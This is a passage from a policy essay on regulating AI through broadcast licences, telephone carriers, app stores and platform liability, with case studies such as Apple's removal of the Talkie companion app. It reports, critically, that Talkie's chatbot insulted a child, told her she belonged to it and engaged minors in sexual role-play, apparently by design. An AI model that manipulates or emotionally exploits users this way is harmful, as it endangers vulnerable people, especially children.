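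The FCC still uses this method. In the speech *Finding the Angel of the Public Interest*, Commissioner Trusty (2026) describes a rule that bars stations from signing network contracts that would stop them from replacing unsuitable programmes.

The same approach could in principle reach AI companies. A regulator could refuse a licence to any station that buys synthetic video from a supplier that does not mark its output as artificial, and the supplier would have to mark it or lose those customers. The regulator's leverage depends on how much the supplier needs the licensed companies. In 1941, radio networks had almost no way to reach listeners except through licensed stations. A small firm that makes AI newsreaders for television might be in a similar position, but OpenAI and Google could lose every television station in the country as a customer with little effect on their business.

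### What licensing authorities have done about AI

Ofcom has relied on its existing code to regulate synthetic media in broadcasting. *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming*, a note to licence holders from April 2023, lists the rules that already apply. Programmes must not materially mislead the audience, news must be duly accurate, and broadcasters must not treat people unfairly or invade their privacy without justification. Ofcom advised channels to consider whether their checks needed to change, and repeated the guidance before the May 2024 elections in its *Election Note to Broadcasters 2024*. Its 2026 strategy keeps this approach and lets broadcasters use AI without asking permission if they are confident they can do so responsibly, although Ofcom's research found that synthetic media could reduce trust in news and that live programmes were hard to check.

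This approach saves Ofcom from writing a new rule for every technology. It works well for a faked video of a minister, which breaks the accuracy rule however the faker made it. It works less well for an AI presenter that reads accurate news. No rule in the 2023 note expressly requires a channel to tell viewers that the presenter is artificial, so the channel would be in breach only if Ofcom judged that the omission had misled them.

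Tanzania may have gone further, but the evidence is weak. Slides from a May 2026 industry webinar, Broadcast Media Africa's *Artificial Intelligence & Broadcast Compliance*, report a 90-day suspension of a Tanzanian media house for using AI-generated presenters without complying with regulations. The slides don't name the company or date the suspension. The Tanzania Communications Regulatory Authority (TCRA) did impose two 90-day suspensions in the preceding months, but for different reasons. TCRA's *Taarifa kwa Umma* (2025) accuses the online forum JamiiForums of misleading the public and insulting the government and the president. TCRA's *Tangazo kwa Umma* (2026) accuses the digital broadcaster Jambo TV of misleading the public about an inquiry into election violence. Without a TCRA notice that mentions AI presenters, the reported case is not a reliable precedent.

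The FCC came closest to writing an AI rule for broadcasters. In July 2024 it voted three to two to propose requiring broadcasters, cable companies and satellite companies to ask buyers of political advertisements whether these contained AI-generated content. If so, the broadcaster would have to announce it on air and record it in a public file. The proposal covered advertisements by candidates and outside groups, and it did not ban AI-generated content. Brendan Carr, who voted against it, objected that viewers would see a label on a television advertisement but not on the same advertisement online. The FCC did not adopt the rule before that November's election. In January 2025 Carr became chairman and the proposal's supporters lost their majority.

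### Why a station must broadcast a candidate's deepfake

The 2024 proposal would have required only a label, and the FCC could hardly have required more for candidates' advertisements. Under section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934, a station that gives or sells airtime to a legally qualified candidate cannot censor what the candidate broadcasts. Commercial stations must also give candidates for federal office reasonable access to airtime, and a station that repeatedly refuses can lose its licence. In *Farmers Educational & Cooperative Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a station cannot be liable for defamation in a speech it was forbidden to cut.

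Suppose a Senate candidate buys a 30-second advertisement, speaks in it, and includes a faked recording of the opponent confessing to bribery. The station's manager may know that the recording is fake and still have to broadcast it. Congress had good reason for the rule, since a station owner who could edit candidates' messages could favour one party. But the rule also prevents stations from blocking political deepfakes by candidates, who have the strongest motive to use them. The opponent can buy time to reply or sue the candidate, but neither is likely to undo the effect of an advertisement in the last days of a campaign.

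The protection covers only a candidate's own use of airtime. A station can reject an advertisement from a party committee or an independent group, and it risks a defamation suit if it knowingly broadcasts a false one. Whether a station may refuse a deepfake therefore depends on who paid for it.

The 2026 midterm elections showed how much material such rules would have to cover. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that spending to promote AI-generated advertisements had reached $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. Many used AI only to replace stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent did not disclose it. The FCC's proposed label would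 have helped viewers of the videos that ran on television but would not have applied to copies on social media.

### Robocalls and the carrier database

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to stay home and save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with voice-cloning software. The call displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

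The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller's number. New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls onto the telephone network, settled with the FCC for $1 million. Weeks after the calls, the FCC ruled that a cloned voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law, so callers generally need the recipient's consent before using one in a robocall.

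Lingo's breach concerned the caller's number. Lingo had not listened to the calls, and the FCC did not expect it to. When a call enters the American network over the internet, the first carrier attaches a digital signature that shows other carriers how much it knows about the caller. An A rating means that the carrier knows the customer and knows the customer may use the number displayed. A B rating means that it knows only the customer, and a C rating means that it can vouch for neither. Lingo gave the fake Biden calls an A although the number belonged to somebody else. In the settlement, it agreed to check its customers and their right to use their numbers before vouching for them.

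The FCC can remove a phone company from its Robocall Mitigation Database, a more powerful sanction than a fine because the company's customers can then no longer reach most American telephones. Every company that carries voice calls must file an entry in the database describing what it does to keep illegal robocalls off its network. Since September 2021, carriers have had to refuse calls that come directly from a company without an entry. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies whose entries were deficient.

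Like New York's registration of large developers, an entry in the database needs no approval, but being able to remove it gives the FCC most of the power that a licence would. Other carriers enforce the rule, and can do so automatically by checking a list. The rule also covers foreign carriers that send calls displaying American numbers. The FCC would struggle to fine these carriers, so it controls them through the American companies that receive their calls, much as it controlled the radio networks through their stations. The main weakness is easy entry, because the owners of a removed company can try to file again under another name.

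The database is effective against mass calling, whatever technology produced the voice. It is much less effective against a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice and calls one pensioner from an ordinary mobile phone. The carrier would notice nothing unusual unless it listened to the call, which few people would want.

### Licence power and disfavoured speech

Unlike a telephone carrier, whose duties concern numbers and customers, a broadcaster has duties about what it says to the public. The main objection to broadcast licences is that a government can use them to punish speech it dislikes. This became an active dispute in the United States in 2026.

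On 28 April the FCC, under Carr, ordered the eight television stations that ABC owns to apply early to renew their licences. The licences had between two and five years left, according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* (2026). The FCC said it was concerned that Disney, ABC's parent company, had broken equal employment rules through its diversity programmes. The order came shortly after President Donald Trump, infuriated by a joke by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel, called for Kimmel's dismissal. The FCC had not demanded early renewal in more than half a century and had never reviewed all of one network's stations at once, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026).

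On 28 May the FCC (2026) sent all broadcasters a notice setting out the legal case for its authority. Only a limited number of stations can broadcast without interfering with one another, so the government must choose one company for each frequency. That company pays nothing for spectrum that would sell for billions of dollars at auction. In return, Congress requires it to serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". A station that fails to do so may face a fine, a shortened licence, an early renewal or a hearing, and the FCC wrote that it would not hesitate to give the privilege to somebody else. The law firm Wiley noted in *FCC Puts Broadcasters on Notice of Public Interest Expectations* (2026) that ABC filed its eight applications on 28 May and objected that the order was an attempt to suppress free speech.

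The notice's defenders have a respectable argument, because the Supreme Court has accepted the scarcity of frequencies as a reason for regulating broadcasters since the 1943 NBC case. Trusty argues that "public interest" is less vague than it sounds, because statutes, rules and decades of decisions set out most of the duties, such as emergency alerts and equal opportunities for candidates. TV Technology's *FCC Reminds Broadcasters of Their Public Interest Obligations* (2026) quotes a post in which Carr called broadcasters trustees of a scarce public resource. His fellow commissioner Anna Gomez replied that the public interest "does not mean this administration's interests".

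Gomez's reply identifies the weak point, which is that the notice also tells stations to avoid conduct that "undermines the public trust in the broadcast service". Officials could apply those words to almost any programme. The Supreme Court anticipated this problem in the NBC case, where it upheld rules about contracts but observed that choosing among applicants by their political views would raise a wholly different question.

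Disney sued in August. Hearn (2026), in *Disney Is Fighting FCC 'At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court'*, reported Carr's answer that the FCC had made no decision about the licences. This was a reasonable procedural point, since the review might have ended in eight renewals, but Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review on 25 November. She found that the threat of losing a licence was enough to deter an ordinary broadcaster from speaking freely, and that ABC would probably win its retaliation claim. "This is not a close case," she wrote, according to Kunzelman and Bedayn in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. The order is preliminary, and the FCC says it expects to win eventually. AliKhan also declined to forbid informal threats against the network, because ABC had not specified what they might be.

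The rules on early renewal made this pressure possible. Ofcom can fine a channel only if it is satisfied that the channel has broken a licence condition. The FCC, by contrast, can demand an early renewal whenever it considers one essential to an investigation, so ABC had to defend all eight licences before anyone had found a breach. A requirement to prove a breach first would remove some of the opportunity for abuse, but not all of it. Even the British licence obliges a channel to leave out any matter that a government minister specifies in a formal notice, though the channel may tell its viewers about the notice.

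Tanzania requires such licences for online content too, which allowed its regulator, TCRA, to suspend the website JamiiForums and Jambo TV, which publishes on YouTube and Instagram, for 90 days each. TCRA suspended Jambo TV over posts that asked whether a presidential commission would hold anyone accountable for the killing of protesters, while the commission was preparing to report. The outlet had already deleted the posts on TCRA's instructions, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Tanzania suspends Jambo TV for querying inquiry into post-election killings* (2026). The Chanzo's *Regulator Suspends Digital Broadcaster Ahead of Highly Anticipated Post-Election Unrest Report* (2026) adds that the outlet had changed its name twice after earlier trouble with TCRA, which had refused to renew its licence in 2022.

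Muffett (2025), in *Next time someone suggests that online platforms should be licensed remember that…*, quotes the British internet lawyer Graham Smith, who calls broadcast licensing the exception in the law of free expression, "and a dangerous one at that". American law offers similar grounds for caution about licensing chatbots for what they say. According to the FCC's notice, newspapers, streaming services and the internet do not carry broadcasters' duties because the government does not have to choose who may use them. An AI product does not need a frequency, so the argument that has justified broadcast licences for 80 years would not support a licence for a chatbot's opinions. A licence that concerned only a model's security or its ability to help make weapons would raise fewer difficulties.

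### Streaming, websites and private chat

American broadcast rules do not cover streaming services, podcasts or websites, and campaigns can move there at little cost. Other laws give online platforms some duties over deepfakes, but those platforms do not need a licence. Private conversations are even harder for a broadcast regulator to oversee. Everyone who watches a channel sees the same programme, so one complaint and one recording are enough to investigate it. A chatbot gives each user a different answer, which usually only the user and the company can see. A rule that copied Ofcom's 60-day recording requirement would let officials read people's private conversations, including what they had told a chatbot about their health.

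Telephone carriers fit Kraakman's conditions for enlisting a gatekeeper much better than broadcasters do. Penalties deter callers poorly, because many callers are abroad and even Kramer, who was identified, was acquitted. Carriers earn money from the calls, so they have little reason of their own to refuse them. They can check a customer's identity and number at little expense, without judging what anyone says. A mass caller also needs a carrier to reach ordinary telephones, though scammers can move to messaging apps.

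Broadcasters have more reason to police themselves, since a station that airs a fake damages its own reputation and may face a lawsuit. They can also examine an advertisement before it runs, although a good fake may be hard to recognise. But they fail Kraakman's requirement that a gatekeeper can reliably prevent the wrong, because American stations are not allowed to refuse a candidate's own deepfake, and an outside group whose deepfake is refused can post it online the same day.

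## App stores

Broadcast regulators can hardly police a chatbot's private answers, but most people get the chatbot from Apple or Google, which run the app stores on nearly all phones outside China. Although no government licenses these stores, the two companies have power over app makers similar to a licensing authority's. They decide who may sell, set and revise the conditions, and can withdraw permission.

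### How a store controls an app

An iPhone runs only programs with a digital signature that Apple recognises. The App Store is therefore the only ordinary way to install an app, except where the law makes Apple accept rival stores, as in the European Union and Japan. Android phones can install apps from other sources, but the user must first change a setting and dismiss warnings.

A company that wants to sell through either store goes through much the same process:

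1. It opens a developer account, for which Apple charges $99 a year and Google $25 once. If the store closes the account, the company loses all its apps there.
2. It submits the app, and later every update, for review. Apple's rules prohibit pornography and hidden features. An app that carries its users' own content must also filter it and let people report abuse.
3. It answers a questionnaire about the app's content, and the store converts the answers into an age rating.
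4. After approval, the store can still reject an update or remove the app, and the company can appeal.

Apple said it reviewed about 7.7 million submissions in 2024 and rejected 1.9 million. In its lawsuit with the games company Epic, it said it had more than 500 reviewers. If 500 people shared the work equally, each would handle almost 300 submissions a week. A reviewer with that workload can open an app, try its main features and compare them with the description, but cannot spend a month talking to a companion chatbot to find out whether it becomes possessive. The model also usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change how the chatbot behaves without submitting anything to the store.

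Removing an app from a store stops new downloads and updates there, but copies already on people's phones normally keep working until an operating system update breaks them. The company's website and its listing in the other store also stay up. Apple and Google can delete apps from phones remotely, as Google did with dozens of malicious apps in 2011, but they keep that power mainly for malware.

### The Talkie case

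Talkie is an app in which users create AI characters and talk to them by text or voice, often romantically. MiniMax, an AI developer in Shanghai, launched it in 2023 and runs it through a Singapore subsidiary, SUBSUP. According to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally* (2026), Talkie had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026 and was especially popular in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, together brought in more than 60 percent of MiniMax's income in 2024.

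In November 2026 Australia's ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, published a joint investigation into children's use of the app. 雷科技's *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026), a Chinese account of the investigation, describes a mother who read her twelve-year-old daughter's conversations on New Year's Eve 2024. The girl had asked a character called Max for the worst words it knew, and it told her she was worthless. When she wrote that it had made her cry, it apologised, praised her looks and told her she belonged to it.

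An American mother learned that her daughters, aged ten and thirteen, had been using Talkie on a second phone and deleting the app after each session. The older girl took part in sexual role-play every day. Because the girls had to download the app again each time, a store that checked ages would have had many chances to stop them, if it could tell that a child was using the phone.

MiniMax's rules barred the characters from bullying minors and producing explicit sexual content. But Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, reports from internal documents that the company aimed to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" with users and told engineers to penalise chatbots that could not keep a conversation going. Code MiniMax had published instructed characters to be "close, protective, and possessive". MiniMax did not respond to the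 ABC's requests for comment. If the documents are representative, the possessive conversations followed from the product's design, which an app reviewer would not normally see.

Reports differ on when Apple acted. Reuters' *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026), published on 27 November, dates the removal to that week. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) gives the day as Wednesday, which readers on 26 November would have taken to mean the 25th. But the tracking service CompanionHunt found that Talkie disappeared between 17 and 18 November from all 51 national App Stores that offered it, according to Faisal. CompanionHunt's date is the most credible because it comes from the App Store listings, while the news reports followed the investigation's publication on 25 November. The 18th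 was also a Wednesday, which may explain the discrepancy.

The press seems to have prompted the removal, since the app was gone within about a day of reporters giving Apple their evidence. Apple confirmed that the removal was worldwide and gave sexual content as the reason, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Google Play, where people had downloaded Talkie more than 50 million times, still offered it on 24 November. The website and the copies already on iPhones also kept working.

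The reported age ratings also conflict. Reuters and IANS give Talkie's rating as 18+ in both stores, but Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, found that Google's American listing was still rated Teen (13 and over) on 28 November. Both can be right, because Google Play uses different rating bodies in different regions, so the same questionnaire can produce an adult rating in one country and a teenage rating in another. Apple's page for an earlier version of the app, the App Store's *Talkie*, had a rating of 17+, the highest on Apple's scale until the company introduced 18+ in 2025.

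MiniMax also set its own minimum age of 14 or 16, depending on the country. Users simply stated their age, so neither this limit nor the ratings kept children out. A survey by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that about 50,000 Australians aged 10 to 17 had used Talkie. Ofcom research found that about 3 percent of British children aged 8 to 14 had visited it in one month.

### Talkie's earlier disappearance

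Talkie had left Apple's store once before, in 2024. Chen, in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*, reported "technical reasons" for its absence in the United States, while Faisal attributes the removal to objectionable content that users had created. MiniMax returned in 2025 with a new app called Talkie Lab. Its store description, preserved in AppFollow's *Talkie Lab*, called it a "versatile multimodal AI experience" for creative work and productivity. A reviewer who relied on that description would have had little reason to expect romantic companions. This shows how much a store depends on what a company tells it, but it does not prove that MiniMax deceived Apple, since the company may have added or expanded the companions later.

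MiniMax's prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing reportedly stated that average daily downloads fell by about 16,800 while Talkie was missing from Apple's store. At that rate, Talkie would have lost about 500,000 downloads over 30 days. The fall suggests that removal reduces new installations, but it is weak evidence about cause, because a company has no reason to keep advertising to iPhone users who can't install its app, and because downloads rise and fall for other reasons. A fall of 16,800 would also matter much more if the app usually had 20,000 daily downloads than if it had 200,000.

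The figure is even less informative about harm to children. It leaves out existing users, who could continue as before, and doesn't show how many of the missing users were minors. Some people who did not install Talkie may have used its website or chosen another companion app. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) had reported in June that former users of Character.AI, which stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, were moving to smaller services. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI from Romania with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age checks would only drive users away. He had an interest in saying so, though he had also raised his own app's minimum age from 13 to 16.

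Talkie was the largest of several companion apps to leave Apple's store from mid-October 2026. Removing many similar apps at once makes it harder for an iPhone user to switch between them, but has little effect while Google Play and the web remain open.

### Apps that undress people in photographs

Stores should find it easier to detect "nudify" apps, which use AI to make a fake nude image from an ordinary photograph. The harm occurs on first use, so a reviewer can find it in minutes with a test photograph.

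In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that investigates large technology companies, reported finding 55 such apps in Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, with some in both. It tested them on AI-generated pictures of women. It calculated from estimates by the analytics firm AppMagic that people had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times and spent $117 million in them. The download figure overstates the abuse, because some were general image or video tools and many customers may never have used them to undress anyone in a picture.

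At the stores' usual commission of 15 to 30 percent, Apple and Google would have received roughly $18 million to $35 million of that spending. That is a small sum for either company, so inattention is a likelier explanation than greed. The stores were also able to act against the apps. Apple said it removed 28 after the group contacted it, and Google suspended several. They were less willing to act against large companies, and kept X and its chatbot Grok when people used them for the same purpose that month.

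Developers have since found ways to hide the feature. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps that concealed deepfake tools behind ordinary functions, after an investigation uncovered a network designed to evade review. Reviewers need much longer to find a hidden function than to check whether a photo editor does what its description promises.

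In July 2026 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sent a letter demanding that Apple and Google act on these apps. The letter is not a court order, but Chiu can sue over unfair business practices under California law. In 2024 he used that power to sue the operators of 16 undressing websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. Many users evidently didn't need an app store, so removing the apps makes the tools harder to find but leaves them widely available.

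Even so, removing these apps is useful, because many people who misuse them are probably not determined offenders. A schoolboy who sees an advertisement for a free photo app and uses it to humiliate a classmate might not have searched for an obscure website and paid its operator instead. A store can prevent much of this casual abuse with little loss to anyone else, because the function has hardly any legitimate use.

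### Australia's codes

Australia has made both AI services and app stores responsible for keeping children away from adult material. Since 9 March 2026, industry codes registered under its Online Safety Act have required AI companions and chatbots that can produce sexual or other harmful content either to check that users are adults or to prevent such content. The codes for app stores cover age ratings and downloads of adult apps. A company that breaks a code can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

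Reuters surveyed the 50 most popular text-based AI services about a week before the codes took effect. Nine had introduced age checks or announced plans for them. Another 11 filtered content for everyone or planned to block Australians, and the remaining 30 had taken no apparent steps. The survey doesn't measure how many complied after the deadline. The results suggest why a regulator would want to involve app stores, since many of these services have no staff or assets in Australia. eSafety warned at the time that it might act against app stores and search engines that gave access to services breaking the rules.

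In its inquiries into four AI companion services, eSafety also found that the companies relied on app-store age ratings to safeguard children, while the stores based those ratings on what the companies had told them. The regulator found serious gaps in the companies' basic protections.

In February 2026, Apple started blocking downloads of 18+ apps in Australia, Brazil and Singapore until it had confirmed that the account holder was an adult. It can sometimes confirm this from information it already has, such as the age of the account. Access now depends on the app's rating, so a known fourteen-year-old cannot download a companion app rated 18+ but can download the same app if it has a Teen rating.

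From January 2027, Apple will require apps that offer romantic AI companions to have an 18+ rating. In countries where Apple checks ages, children will lose access to these apps through its store. Elsewhere, the rating will mainly help parents who have already set up the phone's parental controls. The rule would not have affected Talkie, which already had an 18+ rating from Apple when reporters found children using it.

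Australian law also allows eSafety to order a store to stop offering an app, normally within 24 hours. This power covers only the most serious illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse. People in Australia must have been able to use the app to post such material at least twice in the previous year, and its provider must have ignored an earlier removal notice. The power would not cover an AI companion that is cruel to a lonely teenager. The proposed Digital Duty of Care law would address that harm at its source, with penalties of up to A$100 million for companies that fail to protect young people from emotional dependence on AI companions.

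### State age laws for American stores

Several American states want app stores to check every user's age, whatever app they download. Texas passed the most prominent of these laws, SB 2420, in 2025. A store would have to verify whether each new account holder was under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. It would also have to link each minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent for every download and purchase. The store would then pass the user's age group to the app's developer, who could no longer plausibly claim not to know that a user was a child.

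| State law | What it requires | Start date in the law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, SB 2420 | Age verification by the store, and a parent's consent for each download by a minor | 1 January 2026 |
| Utah, SB 142 | Much the same, with a right for families to sue from the end of 2026 | May 2026 |
| Louisiana, HB 570 | Much the same | July 2026 |
| California, AB 1043 | The person who sets up a device enters the user's age, and the operating system passes an age group to apps | 1 January 2027 |

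These laws leave parents to decide whether to approve an app and do not require the store to judge whether a chatbot is dangerous. Parents depend on the same ratings as everyone else. A mother in Texas who received a request for Talkie from Google Play would have seen a Teen rating and might have approved the app without learning about its romantic characters.

On 23 December 2025, nine days before the Texas law was due to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman blocked it. He compared it to a law requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's permission before selling a child a book. The law exempted certain apps, such as those of emergency services and some testing organisations, which helped persuade him that it treated speech differently based on its content. He therefore applied the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a state to use the least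 restrictive way of achieving a compelling aim. Texas appealed.

Texas could point to its Supreme Court victory six months earlier in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Court upheld a Texas law that required pornography sites to verify users' ages, and it applied a more lenient test because the state may keep such material from children. SB 2420 is much broader, since a sixteen-year-old would need permission to download a newspaper, a dictionary or a prayer app. A state law that covered only sexual AI companions would be much closer to the one the Court upheld. It would still leave difficult questions about chatbots that are manipulative but not sexual, because the government's power over obscene material does not extend to emotional dependence.

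### National removals: DeepSeek and TikTok

Governments have also used stores to act against a particular foreign company. DeepSeek's chatbot was among the most downloaded apps in the world in late January 2025, and its privacy policy provided for storing users' data in China. Italy's data protection authority asked the company what data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from the Italian versions of both stores on 29 January, probably because of the inquiry. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data the next day.

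South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek itself to suspend downloads on 15 February 2025. Existing users could still open the app, and the website still worked, so the regulator advised people not to enter personal information. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy and returned to the stores on 28 April. The suspension did little to protect existing users, but it gave a foreign company a commercial reason to negotiate.

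Germany had less success with direct pressure. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek either to stop its unlawful transfers of German users' data to China or to withdraw its app, and the company did neither. In June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. A store must examine such a report and decide what to do, but the report is not a removal order. The stores' compliance departments thus had to make a judgement about international data transfers, which courts have taken years to settle in other cases.

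None of these measures affected DeepSeek's open-weight models, which people in Italy or Korea could still run on their own computers without sending any data to China. The privacy regulators had no reason to object to that, but a government worried about the model's capabilities would have gained almost nothing from removing the app.

The United States went further than any of these regulators with TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024 Congress passed a law prohibiting app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating the app unless ByteDance sold it. The penalty for a store or host was $5,000 for each American user who obtained or kept access through its service. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. The law placed the direct duty on American companies, which could not ignore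 it as a foreign owner might.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. It accepted that preventing China from collecting sensitive data about so many Americans was an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech. Because the Court relied on that interest, the ruling offers much less support for removing an AI app over the opinions in its output.

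The law took effect two days later, and Apple and Google removed TikTok. TikTok also shut down its American service for several hours, so installed copies stopped working, and restored it after President-elect Donald Trump promised not to penalise the companies that kept it running. The hosts resumed quickly, but the stores did not restore the app until 13 February, after they had received written assurances from the Justice Department. A duty on hosts can therefore disable copies that users have already installed, which removal from a store cannot do, because an installed app is of little use without its servers. The case also showed that a severe penalty depends on a government willing to impose it. Trump postponed enforcement repeatedly until a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American service in January 2026.

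This law does not cover every foreign chatbot. Apart from TikTok and other ByteDance apps, it covers only services that have over a million monthly users and let people see content made by other users, and the president must first find that the service threatens national security. Talkie might qualify because its users share the characters they create, but a chatbot that shows its answers only to the person who asked probably would not.

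### Privacy, speech and over-removal

Age checks put adults' personal information at risk. Apple objected that the Texas law would make it collect sensitive personal information from someone who only wanted a weather app. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from one of its contractors.

Supporters of store-level checks, including Meta, reply that one age check by Apple or Google is safer than separate checks by dozens of apps, each with its own contractor. The argument is good if children would otherwise have to prove their age to every app. Meta would also gain from store-level checks, because the duty would move from Meta to its competitors. The privacy loss is smallest when a store checks only people who want adult apps, uses information it already has and passes on an age group without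 a name or birth date. Apple's approach in Australia is much closer to this than the Texas law.

Removal raises a different problem, since a store usually loses little by rejecting a small app and risks bad publicity or a penalty by keeping it. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app on which people reported sightings of immigration agents, at the US attorney general's request. Officials said the app endangered the agents, while its developer said it was lawful speech. Apple acted before any judge had ruled on the question. In 2024 Apple removed a number of apps that help people get around state censorship from its Russian store, at the demand of Russia's communications regulator. State control is more systematic in China, where app stores check whether an AI service has registered with the authorities.

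Procedural safeguards can reduce the problem. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires a store to give reasons for removing an app, consider an appeal and allow outside dispute resolution. Governments could also publish their removal requests and submit them to a court within a fixed time. These safeguards would make little difference in Russia, but they would have helped in the ICEBlock case. They would not delay the removal of an app that makes fake nude images of children, because the store could remove it first and hear the appeal afterwards.

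### Two private judges and open markets

Apple and Google reached different decisions about Talkie on much the same evidence. Their disagreement could be healthy, since neither company can then ban an app from every phone, but it also means that a child's protection depends on which phone a parent bought. Both companies also have commercial interests in the AI market, which makes even honest decisions about AI apps hard to trust. Google makes the Gemini chatbot and can remove its competitors from Google Play. In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that Apple favoured ChatGPT in its store, which Apple denies.

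Governments use competition law to try to reduce Apple's and Google's power by letting users get apps elsewhere. The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones since March 2024, and a similar Japanese law took full effect in December 2025. In the United States, a federal court ordered Google in 2024 to open Android further to competing stores, after Epic persuaded a jury that Google had maintained an illegal monopoly. Epic and Google later proposed a settlement with different terms.

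When there are more app stores, developers have more ways around a removal. In February 2025 AltStore PAL, a rival European store, released Hot Tub, a pornography app that Apple's rules would have kept off the iPhone. Apple scans apps from other stores for malware and fraud but does not apply its content rules to them. It objected that the EU had forced it to allow the app. The Digital Markets Act lets Apple take strictly necessary measures to protect the security of its devices, but this does not cover enforcing its content rules.

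The conflict is narrower than Apple suggests. Competition law restricts what Apple may impose on its rivals, but it does not stop a legislature from giving every store the same duty. A law could require AltStore to check ages for adult apps just as the App Store does. Enforcement would be harder, because a regulator would have to supervise many small stores, some of them abroad, and users could move from one to another. But a legislature that relied on Apple's own rules would leave child safety to a company that can change those rules at any time.

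California's law is easier to combine with open markets because it puts the age information in the phone's operating system. Every store and app can then use the same age group, and Apple does not have to approve the apps. The law's weakness is that it accepts whatever age someone enters when setting up the device. Parents who set up a child's phone can enter the correct age, but the American sisters who used Talkie on a second phone could have entered any age.

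## Liability of platforms and sellers

Liability makes a company pay after harm occurs, whereas a store's age checks try to prevent it. The threat of liability changes a company's conduct beforehand only if the company expects to lose in court, and app stores in the United States have had little reason to expect that. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a proposed class action that accused Google of advertising its Play Store as safe while offering many apps that swindled people with fake cryptocurrency investments. A federal judge in California ruled that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 barred the claims and dismissed them with permission to amend.

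Section 230 gives platforms immunity for other people's content. Other laws make a platform responsible once somebody reports an illegal item, require it to look for risks in its own service, or make companies pay for defective products even if they were not careless. These laws differ mainly in what a company must know before it can be liable, and when.

| Form of liability | What the company must know | When its duty begins | Main examples |
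|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Nothing; even a warning does not make it liable | Never, for content that others supplied | US Section 230 |
| Notice and removal | That a particular item is illegal or has been reported | When it receives a valid notice or learns of the item | US Take It Down Act; EU Digital Services Act |
| Duty to assess and reduce risk | The foreseeable dangers of its own service | Before anyone is hurt | UK Online Safety Act; EU rules for very large platforms |
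| Defective product | Nothing; the injured person must show the defect | When it supplies the product | EU Product Liability Directive; US state law |

### Immunity for other people's content

Under Section 230, a court cannot treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user advertised T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly complained to AOL, but a federal appeals court held that AOL was not liable even after it knew about the posts.

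The immunity does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property, sex trafficking or a company's own content. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* quotes the statute's definition of a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore both be providers of the same item. In 2008 an appeals court applied this definition to Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site that made users answer questions about the sex and sexual orientation of the people they would live with. The court held that the site had helped to develop that part of each profile and had no immunity for it, but was immune for what users wrote in an open comment box.

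### Content from the platform's own model

Jess Miers, then of the industry group Chamber of Progress, argued that Section 230 immunity should cover generative AI because its output depends entirely on what users ask for, according to GZERO Media. Miers conceded that this would be hard to establish in court. But the lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending the immunity as far as possible, and that some had excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to rule out immunity for AI output, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

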